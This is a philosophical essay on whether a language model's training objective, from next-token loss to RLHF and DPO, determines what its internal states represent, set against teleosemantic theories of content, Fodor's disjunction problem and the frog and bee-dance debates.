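# Can a training objective fix what a model's internal states represent?

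## What it would mean for training to fix content

A large language model is an artificial neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to come next, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It gains its abilities through training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of the network's error chosen by engineers. Researchers who look inside such a network often report that its internal states represent cities, dates, true statements or the wishes of a user. Philosophers disagree about what would make such a report correct, and much of their disagreement concerns how far training determines what the states represent.

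Latitude is a convenient example. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran 39,585 place names through Llama-2, a family of models trained only on text. They recorded the activity inside the network at the end of each name and fitted a linear formula to predict the place's coordinates from it. For the largest model, the formula accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude among names held back from the fitting. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried the same thing without a language model, using fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words tend to appear near each other. Averages of these lists recovered 50 to 59 per cent of the variation. In the lists, names of southern places, for instance, lie closer to words like *dengue* than names of northern places do.

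The state inside Llama-2 might represent how far north a city lies, or it might represent a pattern in how people write about the city. Suppose writers have long put some small town in the wrong half of its country, and the network's state matches what they wrote. The state is wrong if it represents latitude but accurate if it represents the pattern of writing, even though the numbers in the network are the same in both cases.

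### How training works

Before training starts, a program cuts text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and gives each an index number in a fixed vocabulary. At every position in a text the network outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The next-token loss, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it, adds up how badly those probabilities fit the token that really came next:

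$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\mathbf{x} \in D} \; \sum_{i} \log p_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_0, \dots, x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D$ for the collection of texts, $\mathbf{x}$ for one text in it, and $p_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_0, \dots, x_i)$ for the probability the network gives the actual next token, given the tokens before it. If the text is "Oslo is the capital of Norway" and the network gives "Norway" a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.1 to the loss, whereas a probability of 0.01 would add about 4.6. This loss is usually called cross-entropy loss, and the weights that minimise it make the whole collection most probable.

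Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) pictures a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights and the height is the loss. The procedure works out which direction is steepest downhill from the present setting and takes a small step that way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Researchers call the long first stage of such steps, on a very large body of text, pre-training.

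A network that has only been pre-trained does little except continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a base model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the right name, but its text then drifts to governors, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops. Part of that further training is preference tuning, which raises the probability of the kind of answer that human or automated judges prefer.

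The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Judges compare pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, and engineers train a second network, the reward model $r$, to give the chosen answer $y_c$ a higher score than the rejected answer $y_r$. The assumption is that the probability of a judge's choosing $y_c$ equals $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model, written $\pi_\theta$, then changes so as to maximise

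$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that drift.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model. As Lambert derives it, the best possible solution to the expression above gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving that for the reward yields $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. The loss for a pair is then

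$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss falls whenever the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Lambert notes that in practice both answers often become less probable, with the rejected one dropping more. Leading models now also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

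### Vehicles and contents

An internal state is a pattern of activation inside the network while it processes an input. In the Llama-2 models it is a list of between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers for each token at each layer. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) recommend the term because it leaves open whether the state represents anything.

A probe is a small model trained to read a property off these lists. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear regression. With the activations in a matrix $A$ and the true coordinates in $Y$, it finds the matrix $W$ that minimises $\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$, where the last term discourages large entries in $W$. If the probe succeeds on new items, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form. As Gurnee and Tegmark point out, this does not show that the network uses it. Some of the geography may even come from the probe.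 If the network merely registered which country a place is in, a probe could learn the coordinates of each country's centre and assign them to every city in that country.

Researchers test whether a state affects a model's output by changing the state directly, which is called an intervention. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single unit in the smallest Llama-2 whose activity correlated with dates. When they fixed its activity at different values, the model's prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book came out changed.

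Both techniques are for studying vehicles. A vehicle is the physical or computational item that represents something, and its content is what it represents. The content determines when the vehicle is accurate and when it is in error. On a paper map, the ink is the vehicle and the shape of the coast is the content. Someone could know everything about the ink's chemistry and its effect on sailors and still need a further reason to say that the line shows the coast at high tide rather than at low tide.

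Correlation alone does not determine what an internal state represents. Baker and colleagues discuss cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a bit of texture. If carrying information were enough for representing, the cell would represent all of these, and nothing would count as misrepresenting one of them. For the same reason, Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, hold that probes and interventions together cannot establish that a state can misrepresent. A theory of representation has to specify what the state is supposed to be about. Many philosophers look for this in the state's function, and teleosemantic theories derive the function from a history of selection, which training might provide for a model.

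Having states with content in this sense does not entail having a mind or being conscious. A network could have a state that is about latitude, and sometimes wrong about it, without having any experiences. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some states of language models are about the world, but they explicitly decline to conclude that the models understand language or have any conception of truth.

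### Three senses of "fix"

The claim that training fixes content can mean that training causes a state to have its content, that being trained a certain way is part of what it is for the state to have that content, or that training is evidence of what the content is. Arguments on the subject often shift between these meanings. With a sunburn, for example, exposure to the sun causes the red skin. Exposure is also part of what makes the red skin a sunburn, since the same redness produced by a heat lamp would not be one. And a doctor who hears that the patient spent Saturday on a beach can infer the sunburn from that.

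Training might be related to content in any of three ways. On the constitutive reading, a state is about latitude because of what training selected it to do, so a network with identical weights but no such training history might have states with other contents or none. On the causal reading, training produces a state that is about latitude, but something else makes it about latitude, perhaps how the rest of the network now uses it. On the evidential reading, someone who knows the objective can work out what the states are likely to represent.

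The causal claim is hardly disputed, since training produces nearly everything in the weights, but it is the weakest of the three for this question. Showing that pre-training produced a state from which one can read latitude doesn't settle whether the state represents latitude or the pattern of writing, or whether training helps determine which. The evidential claim needs care because a training objective isn't a complete account of the system it shaped. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that because engineers pre-trained a network to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. Even if a constitutive theory were true, the objective could be poor evidence of content, because an observer may not know which features of a vast training set made the difference.

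The philosophical dispute is mostly about constitution.

### Four things called "the objective"

Like "fix", "the training objective" is unclear. Sometimes it means only the formula, which cannot settle content. The same next-token loss applies, unchanged, to a few million chess games written as sequences of moves and to a century of weather reports. According to *Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on uses of these models in fundamental physics, physicists have applied the same kind of step-by-step prediction to particles. The formula operates on index numbers and probabilities, and token 4,071 may be a bishop's move in one vocabulary and "drizzle" in another. If some state of the chess network is about a bishop and no state of the weather network is, the formula cannot account for the difference, because both networks were trained with it.

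The natural solution is to count the data as part of the objective, and this is the most useful sense of "training objective". *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) shows that the predictions that minimise the loss are the frequencies with which each token follows each string in the training data. But "the data" can mean either the strings alone or the strings together with their origin in people who visited the cities and described them. A theory on which content depends on causal links to the world must include that origin.

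A third candidate is what the designers intended. This seems right for simple instruments. A thermometer's marks mean degrees because its maker meant them to. Millière and Buckner allow that designers' intentions may give some artificial systems their functions. In preference tuning, though, the computed reward differs from what the designers intended. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and lists a bias towards long answers among its known faults. If designers wanted helpful answers and the reward model gave high scores to long ones, a theory based on intentions and one based on the computed reward will assign different functions to the states that training strengthened.

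Finally, the objective may be whatever actually drove the updates. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, supposes that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that for a while hardly anyone writes about it. A network that still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" then fails at the task of naming the capital but succeeds at predicting text. Williams decides which task the network has by asking what stabilised its dispositions. In pre-training, that was the probability of words given the preceding words. The procedure would have reinforced the most likely continuation even if it had been false.

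This seems correct as an account of the immediate cause, but that cause has causes of its own. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove, for simple models of word co-occurrence, that if how often two words appear together depends only on the distance between the things they name, the vectors for those words take on a matching geometry. For the months of the year, that geometry is a circle. The circle largely survives when one deletes every sentence in which two months occur together, and the explanation they offer is that a hidden variable, the season, affects the co-occurrence of many other words. The seasons therefore shaped the vectors through the statistics of text. The training procedure does not by itself settle whether such a distant cause counts as driving the updates.

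### The possible answers

With content, "fix" and "objective" pinned down, the main positions are these:

- Training settles no contents. It shapes vehicles, and content comes from human interpreters or from facts about the network other than its history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues for an alternative to functions that derive from a causal history.
- Training settles contents, but none of them reach the world directly. On the view of *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, states represent co-occurrence statistics after pre-training, and later tuning redirects them towards human beliefs.
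- Preference tuning can settle contents about the world, because judges who favour accurate answers make success depend on the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend this.
- Pre-training alone can sometimes do so, most plausibly in narrow domains such as board games. Coelho Mollo and Millière put this forward more tentatively.
- Training settles content in part. It rules out many candidates and leaves several that fit the same history, so that the network's own use of the state has to decide among them, if anything does. The content that remains may match no human concept, a possibility that Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously in a later post on the Brains Blog.

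## How a history of selection gives a state its function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Both effects are regular, and doctors rely on the sound, but only the pumping explains why hearts exist. Animals whose hearts moved blood well left more offspring with similar hearts, while the sound made no difference to survival. On a historical view of functions, an item's selected function is the effect for which some past process kept or reinforced it. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the sound is a side effect.

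*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defines two ways an item can have a function. Roughly, an item has the function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F and it exists because they did F. An item with no such ancestors can still get a derived function from the device that made it, if that device has the function of bringing about F and normally does so by making items of that kind.

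History matters here because things can fail to perform their functions. Millikan points out that a diseased heart may be unable to pump, yet pumping is still its function, and that a defective can opener may never open a can. She contrasts this with Robert Cummins's account, on which a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. On that account, clouds have the function of making rain because they do so within the water cycle. But a thing must also be capable of performing its function, so the diseased heart has lost the function of pumping. Resemblance to working items cannot determine function either, because a piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one. Average performance cannot determine it, because fertilising eggs is the function of sperm even though almost all of them die without doing so.

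According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, defenders of these theories use "standard" descriptively, to imply nothing about what anyone should do, even though the word sounds prescriptive. Whether a heart falls short of its function is a fact about what it does now and what its ancestors did.

Representations can fail by being false or inaccurate. Suppose a state can perform its function only when some condition holds. The state can still occur when the condition doesn't hold, but then it fails to perform its function. Teleosemantic theories identify the state's content with a condition of this kind, though they disagree about which one.

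### Five theories and a dance

A honeybee that has found nectar flies home and dances. The direction of the dance varies with the direction of the flowers, and how long the bee waggles varies with their distance. Other bees follow the dance and fly out. In Shea's (2018) example in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, two seconds of vertical waggling corresponds to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun.

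Millikan determines the content of a dance by looking at the bees that respond to it, which she calls its consumers. She considers the past occasions on which flying out after such a dance helped colonies survive and reproduce, and asks what had to be true for the flight to help. Nectar had to be 400 metres away towards the sun, so that is the content. Millikan calls this a "Normal" explanation, with a capital letter because Normal occasions may be rare. Other conditions also had to hold, such as constant gravity, but as Shea explains the theory, only the least detailed explanation of the behaviour specific to that dance counts. This excludes gravity, which matters equally to every dance. It also excludes the survival of the hive, which results from successful foraging in general and so can't distinguish a two-second dance from a three-second one.

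The dances also form a system, in which a change in duration or direction corresponds to a change in the place indicated. Even a combination of duration and direction that has never occurred before in the history of bees has content because, according to *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016), its function derives from the past benefits of the whole system for indicating directions and distances.

Papineau's own theory is close to Millikan's. A representation prompts behaviour in a consumer that has some purpose, and the representation's content is the condition that ensures that the behaviour achieves that purpose. The content therefore depends on which effect in the chain counts as the purpose. Papineau uses an item's "specific" function, which is its most immediate effect at the level of analysis where it first appears as a part. The heart's specific function is to pump. Circulating oxygen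 is not specific to it, since oxygen can fail to circulate because of the lungs while the heart does its job. By the same reasoning, the recruited bees' flight is for reaching nectar, so if a bear later eats the honey, neither the flight nor the dance was faulty. In animals with desires, the desires supply the purposes, and a belief's content is the condition under which acting on it would satisfy them.

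Fred Dretske started from the information a state carries. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds and, given the state and certain background conditions, has a probability of one. A state represents what it has the function of indicating. Dretske's favoured examples involve learning. An animal reaches to the right when a light comes on, finds a peanut there and becomes more likely to do it again. The light indicated a peanut on the right, and because this fact explains why the animal formed the habit, it gives the new internal state its content. The bee dance is harder to fit into this account. Natural selection probably shaped the dance, whereas Dretske came to hold that contents can explain behaviour only when learning is involved. Also, if some dancers regularly return from flowers that dry up after they leave,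 the dance may never have indicated nectar with probability one. Millikan's account requires only that dances matched the location of nectar often enough for colonies to benefit.

Karen Neander looked at the mechanism that produces the state. On her account, if selection favoured a visual system because it was disposed to go into a certain state in response to red, then the system has the function of doing so and the state represents red. The system detects red things only through the light they reflect, so it was also selected for responding to that light. Neander argues that the state still represents red rather than the light, because the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the red thing and not the other way round. Her theory covers sensory and perceptual states but, as a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes, not thoughts, beliefs or desires.

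Neander's idea, extended to the dance, can give a different result from Millikan's. Suppose another colony strips the flowers of nectar while the forager is on her way home. On Millikan's theory her dance is false, because the bees that follow it need nectar to be there and it isn't. On a theory like Neander's the dance seems to be accurate, because the mechanism that produces it can respond only to what the forager came across, and she did come across nectar 400 metres away. The two theories also differ on what a frog's visual state represents when the frog snaps at a fly, the standard example in disputes over what a state represents.

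Shea thinks a consumer theory works well enough for bees if it also requires that the dances carried information about nectar during selection. He wants a different theory for brains because, where circuits feed forwards, backwards and sideways, there may be no identifiable part that takes in the representations and produces the behaviour. He therefore begins with what the whole system does. An output is a "task function" of a system if the system produces it robustly, in response to different inputs and in different circumstances, and if some process has stabilised it. The output may have been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by helping an individual organism to stay alive. Deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation. Internal states get their contents from relations that the system exploits in performing such tasks. These relations include correlation,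 as between waggling time and distance, and structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside.

This makes Shea's theory the easiest to apply to an artificial network, where consumers are at least as hard to identify as in brains. But the theory still requires a process that stabilises what the system does.

### Is gradient descent selection?

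Training a network resembles a history of selection in at least one way: the network ends up doing what scored well. One could argue that training gives the network's internal states their functions.

1. Each update to the weights depends on the effects of the network's output on the loss.
2. Those effects depend on the network's internal states.
3. So the internal states of a trained network persist because of their effects.

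The link between updates and internal states is tighter than this bare statement suggests. Take one unit in the network, with activity $h$, and a weight $w$ on a connection leading into it. At a single position in a text, the weight can affect the loss $L$ only by way of the unit, so that

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \cdot \frac{\partial h}{\partial w}$$

The last factor is the rate at which the unit's activity changes with the weight. The factor before it is the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's activity. If more activity would lower the loss, the update shifts the weight so as to produce more activity. If nothing later in the network makes any use of the unit, $\partial L / \partial h$ is zero and the update leaves the weight alone. (The network uses the same weight at every position, so the full calculation adds up many such products.)

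Still, "effects" in the first premise needs a qualification. In Dretske's example, the peanut actually appeared when the animal reached for it. A derivative, by contrast, describes how the loss would change if a weight were slightly different. Gradient descent doesn't try out the altered network before adopting it, and it has no step that discards a change that turned out badly. The premise is defensible because the network's prediction and the score it receives are real events, and the hypothetical effect soon becomes an actual one. For a small enough step of size $\eta$, the loss on the examples in use falls by about $\eta \, \|\nabla L\|^2$. Reinforcement learning resembles an animal's trial and error more closely, since the model produces whole answers and the updates make the rewarded ones more probable.

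The second premise holds for every state the network uses, but not for every state it has, so the conclusion is too broad. Training starts from random weights. If a unit has no effect on the output, reducing the loss doesn't require changing it, and it may keep its initial pattern throughout training. Biologists would not say that such a pattern persisted because of its effects. Other features are by-products of useful ones, as the heart's thump is of its pumping. An update that improves one unit's contribution may also give the activations a regularity that a probe can read but nothing in the network uses.

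So the conclusion applies only to states whose effects on the loss explain why training produced or kept them. A state present by luck at the beginning can still qualify if training would have altered it had it been useless. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that once every member of a species has a trait, selection can keep maintaining it by removing harmful mutations as they arise. Weight decay, which many engineers use, shrinks the weights a little at every step, so a large weight generally lasts only if the loss keeps pushing it back up. A successful probe on the finished network doesn't show whether a state meets the condition, because that depends on the state's history.

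Even the restricted conclusion is only about persistence. It leads to a conclusion about functions only if whatever persists because of an effect has that effect as its function, and as a general principle this is false. In the 1970s Larry Wright defined a thing's function as a consequence of its being there that also explains why it is there. Shea repeats two well-known objections. A small rock in a stream may stay where it is because it holds up a larger rock that pins it in place. A leaking gas hose may go on leaking because the gas overcomes everyone who comes to repair it. Neither the rock nor the leak has a function. Something must distinguish processes that create functions from those that merely keep things in place, and the serious objections to gradient descent as a source of functions are about what that is.

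### Competitors, credit and feedback

One candidate is selection in the strict sense, which requires repeated cycles in which varied items interact with their surroundings and some leave more copies than others as a result. Training a network doesn't work this way, because the network has only one set of weights at a time and each update overwrites the previous weights. No variants compete, unless one counts the separate training runs from which engineers pick the best.

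Ordinary learning faces the same difficulty. Papineau suggests that concepts such as "table" might get their functions from learning, understood as a selection process within one person's lifetime. Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and selection*, had already argued against an earlier version of this suggestion. On Kingsbury's analysis, some learning processes are selection processes but many are not, and defenders of teleosemantics cannot attribute functions to beliefs by assuming that learning is selection. If that is right, gradient descent is in no better position than much of human learning. This offers some reassurance to anyone who thinks that human beliefs get their contents from how people acquired them, but it could equally be a reason to give up that view.

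One reply is to relax the definition of selection. Justin Garson argues that a process counts as selection if it retains some items rather than others, even if it copies none of them. This definition would include the selection of connections in a developing brain. Gradient descent fits even this looser definition imperfectly, because it mostly adjusts the strength of every connection and seldom keeps some while discarding others.

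Another response is to deny that functions require selection. Shea treats learning from feedback as a basis for functions in its own right, as Dretske did, and Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, likewise defends a historical account of what learned behaviour is supposed to do. Shea's example is a rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of the reward centres in its brain. Pressing the lever is useless for survival and may be harmful, yet it becomes a task function of the rat because its consequences explain why the rat now does it. The explanation doesn't have to include why those consequences are reinforcing. People learn to press a key for money, and their history of payment explains the habit whether or not anyone can say why money works as a reward. This helps with the common complaint that a lower loss does a network no good, since Shea's account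 doesn't require it to.

The reply is a good one, but it makes networks a marginal case. In Shea's best cases, natural selection, learning and survival all favour the same outcome, such as finding food, whereas a network has only learning. Shea allows that such marginal cases involve real contents, but adds that if they were the only cases in nature, content would probably not be an important explanatory category.

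It also matters whether pre-training counts as learning from feedback. Shea contrasts such learning with classical conditioning, which finds patterns in what an animal senses, whether or not it acts on them. Someone who has learned a loon's song can complete it after hearing part of it. The general function of the learning mechanism doesn't determine whether the new state is for tracking loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound. Predicting the next token looks rather like completing the song. However, training scores every prediction and uses the score to change the network, which is why Williams counts pre-training as a stabilising process of Shea's kind. That seems right, but the process stabilises an output, the prediction of a token. Without some account of how an internal state contributes to that prediction, the process doesn't give the state a function of its own.

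Gradient descent has been criticised for spreading credit over all the parameters, but natural selection also spreads credit, since it acts on whole organisms. Gradient descent is more discriminating, because it assigns each weight a separate share. But a weight usually contributes to many states, so these shares don't determine how much credit any one state should get. This makes Millikan's account harder to apply, because it requires functions for the producer and the consumer of each representation. Shea needs a function only for the behaviour of the whole system, and can then look for the internal relations that explain its success.

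The philosopher Rosa Cao describes an alternative that doesn't depend on history. On this view, a trait's function is what it is under selection pressure to do, and that pressure depends on the fitness landscape at a given moment. A loss defined over all settings of a model's weights is almost literally such a landscape. But when engineers stop training and release the model with fixed weights, the loss no longer exerts pressure on it. The model's states then either lose their functions or need something in the model's use to sustain them.

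Functions might instead come from the people who build networks. Shea counts intentional design as a source of task functions, though he sets it aside when explaining where content ultimately comes from, because it presupposes the designers' own thoughts. Similarly, on Millikan's account of derived functions, if engineers use gradient descent to produce networks that predict text, the networks have the function of predicting text, whether or not gradient descent is a kind of selection. Both accounts work well for the network as a whole but much less well for its parts, because no engineer intended anything in particular for a given unit in the twentieth layer, and the purpose of the training procedure is as general as that of the mechanism that learned the loon's song.

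### Optimised to reflect

Abram Demski, who writes on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want), proposes a more general version of this idea. In a post called *Teleosemantics!*, he suggests that a symbol means what it "has been optimized to accurately reflect". Optimisation here includes evolution, learning and a speaker's choice of words, so the proposal does not depend on whether gradient descent is selection in the strict sense.

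Demski's main argument is that a map is about a territory because someone adjusted the map to fit the territory. Mutual information can't explain which is about which, because it is symmetric, so the territory carries as much information about the map as the map does about the territory. Likewise, evolution fitted the dance to the nectar, not the nectar to the dance. Demski also prefers this account to the view that a map is about whatever it fits best. A blindfolded person in Paris who believes he is in London may have a detailed picture of his surroundings that is still about them, even if it is wrong throughout.

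Demski acknowledges difficulties. A liar chooses words for the belief they will produce in the listener, and a tactful speaker chooses them partly for what they imply. He concludes that no single thing counts as the meaning of an utterance, and distinguishes what a speaker wants others to believe from what the speaker is trying to represent accurately.

Demski's formula is also difficult to apply to a network's internal states. Millikan and Papineau explain accuracy in terms of successful behaviour, whereas his formula already contains the word "accurately". He explains the word as high mutual information that one can decode through "some specific intended correspondence", but nobody has intended a correspondence for an internal state. The loss rewards accurate token predictions, and it rewards an internal state only for helping with them. A state could help by matching a city's latitude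 or by matching what people tend to write about the city.

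## Misrepresentation and the problem of rival contents

A belief that today is sunny is false on a cloudy day. If it could never be false, it would be hard to say what made it a belief about the weather. For this reason, philosophers often regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

Things that merely indicate other things can't be wrong in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts a child's spots with a sentence. If the spots mean measles, the child has measles, but someone can say "Colleen has measles" when she is well. A theory that bases content on causes and correlations has to explain how a state that starts out as an indicator, like the spots, could become capable of being false, like the sentence.

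### Dogs, horses and poor light

The simplest causal theory holds that a state represents whatever causes it. It leaves no room for error, as four steps show:

1. A person has an internal state that dogs usually cause. Call it DOG. According to the theory, DOG represents dogs.
2. One evening a horse at the far end of a dim field causes DOG. Most people would say that the person has mistaken a horse for a dog.
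3. But horses in poor light are now among the causes of DOG, so according to the theory DOG represents dogs or horses in poor light.
4. The animal in the field is a horse in poor light. DOG is therefore accurate, and there has been no mistake.

The same is true of any other apparent mistake. If a fox, a stuffed dog or a dose of LSD causes DOG, then DOG represents that too. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who made this difficulty famous in the 1980s, called it the disjunction problem because a disjunction, in logic, is an "or" statement.

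Measuring the correlation more carefully doesn't help, because a list of alternatives always fits at least as well as any one item on it:

$$P(\text{dog or horse} \mid \text{DOG}) \;\geq\; P(\text{dog} \mid \text{DOG})$$

If dogs cause the internal state DOG 97 times out of 100 and horses cause it the other three times, the probability of a dog, given DOG, is 0.97, and the probability of a dog or a horse is 1. A rule that assigns each state its best-correlated content would therefore assign DOG the content "dog or horse" rather than "dog".

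One natural repair is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. That excludes the horse in the dim field. But someone in excellent conditions who hears the question "What kind of animal is Fido?" may also go into the state DOG. Fodor also objected that the state might then represent only dogs in good light, and that even if it represents dogs when the light is good, we need a reason to think it still does after sunset. For a language model, it isn't clear what the normal conditions would be. The obvious candidate is text like the training data, but that text contains many falsehoods.

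Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the disjunction problem against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that large models of different kinds come to share an internal geometry because they all approximate the same reality. The evidence for the hypothesis is that inputs that lie close together inside one model tend to do so inside another. Landau and Keren reply that such agreement doesn't determine which of several correlated things the states represent. If the DOG state of every model also responded to horses in poor light, the models would agree perfectly, but their agreement wouldn't show that any of them had misrepresented a horse as a dog. They also cite a later study in which many of the reported similarities disappeared once the researchers corrected for chance correlations, which are more likely in larger models.

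On a teleosemantic theory, a state's content depends on a function, so a horse can cause a DOG state without becoming part of what that state represents. Defenders of the theory then have to show that selection history singles out dogs from everything that regularly accompanied them.

### The distance problem

Light travels from the dog to the eye, forms an image on the retina and sets off the nerve signals that produce the mental representation DOG. DOG correlates with every stage of this chain, and usually more tightly with the later stages than with the dog. Yet when people act on DOG, for example by walking over to pat the dog, their actions are directed at the dog rather than at the retinal image.

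Fred Dretske illustrated the problem with sea bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets draw them towards magnetic north and so downwards, into sediment low in the oxygen that harms them. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. In that case the magnets misrepresent if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured bacteria that found the sediment by following the field, so the history seems to fit both descriptions. Dretske pointed out that a second sense wouldn't help, because if the bacteria could also detect the sediment by its darkness, their state might represent "magnetic north or reduced light".

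His solution at the time was to require that a system be able to keep learning new signs of the same thing. If there is no limit to the signs it can learn, no fixed list of them can be the content. Critics dispute whether this works, and it seems to rule out misrepresentation by an animal's innate senses. Millikan's theory has an easier answer for simple animals. A frog can't feed on reflected light or a retinal image, so neither explains why its feeding mechanism has succeeded in the past.

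For a language model the chain is longer. It runs from a city, through people who lived there or read about it, to sentences, tokens and finally activations. The model receives only the tokens. It can learn many signs of the same city, including nicknames and foreign spellings, but each is another string of text, so on Dretske's proposal the content could be the city or the whole family of strings. On Millikan's proposal, content depends on why the output succeeded, and in pre-training an output succeeds by matching further text.

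### What the frog's state represents

Frogs snap at small dark things that move past them. In a pond these are mostly flies, but a frog will also snap at a pellet on the end of a wire. Activity in certain cells of the visual system triggers the snap, and philosophers have proposed that this activity represents a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. A frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it on the first two proposals, but on the third it has represented the pellet correctly and only failed to get food.

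Millikan chooses food as the content, because snapping helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where the tongue went, and it made no difference whether that food was a fly. One objection is that snapping at an infected fly, or at a healthy fly with a crow nearby, wouldn't have helped, so the content should apparently be "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of indicating all this only if something reaching the frog's eyes carried the information, and nothing did. This reply is only partly convincing, because if a passing dark shape is a good enough sign of food, it is presumably almost as good a sign of uninfected food.

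Neander holds that the frog's state represents a small dark moving thing. The frog's visual system isn't sensitive to nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. She also argues that this content suits the scientific explanation of how frogs see. Her theory still allows for error, though error is harder to produce. A frog with a damaged thalamus may try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own leg, and its state is then false.

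Shea starts from the outcome that selection stabilised, the capture of prey, and looks for the correlation that explains it most directly. The correlation between the cells and small dark things explains how frogs got fed only if one adds that such things are usually nutritious, whereas the correlation with flying food explains it without that addition. So the state is about the prey, although Shea accepts that nothing determines whether its content is "fly" or "flying nutritious object".

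Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, objects that all of these correlations are equally real and that the frog exploits each of them. Egan argues that the explanation in terms of food is simpler only because someone has already described the frog's task as getting food, and that the preference for simple explanations is the theorist's. Egan concludes that content is a convenient gloss on facts that one could state without it. Shea answers that explanatory relations are objective features of the world. Egan's objection is weaker against the choice of task than against the choice among correlations once the task is given, because it is a biological fact that nourishment kept frogs alive.

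### Fodor's charge against selection

In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor denies that selection can settle even what the task is. Suppose the small dark moving things in a pond are exactly the flies. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small dark moving things will then eat the same meals and leave equally many offspring, so selection for frogs of one sort also favors frogs of the other. The claim that frogs were selected *for* catching flies adds that they would have done badly in a pond where most of the dark specks were airgun pellets.

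Fodor asks what could make such a claim true. When people breed plants or animals, their intentions make it true. A grandmother who breeds zinnias for market selects them for their price and not their roots, even if the zinnias that fetch the best price always have the most elaborate roots. But natural selection has no intentions. A scientific law about which traits are selected might make the claim true instead, but Fodor doubts that there are such laws, because whether it helps an animal to be big or green depends on its other traits and its surroundings.

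According to *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, the most common answer to the problem is some version of the "Target of Selection Argument". The argument is roughly that selection is a causal process, and that when two properties always occur together, one may do the causing while the other does nothing. Frogs survived because their prey was nourishing, not because it was dark. The philosopher Elliott Sober imagines a filter with round holes and a batch of pebbles in which all the round ones happen to be red. Only red pebbles get through, but the filter selects for shape. Fodor accepts this in a note because the filter's structure means that a green round pebble would have passed. He thinks natural selection is different because it involves competition, whereas the filter would work with a single pebble.

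Gradient descent is a fixed procedure, so anyone with the code and the data can work out how a different text would have changed the weights, and engineers can retrain the network on altered text to check. Fodor's doubt that anything makes the relevant counterfactuals true therefore has little force here. But these counterfactuals may not support the view that the model's states represent things in the world. Training would have produced the same weights if a city had been somewhere else but every sentence about it had stayed the same, and different weights if the sentences had changed but the city had stayed where it was. This favours the view that the states represent text, unless the city's part in causing the sentences also counts.

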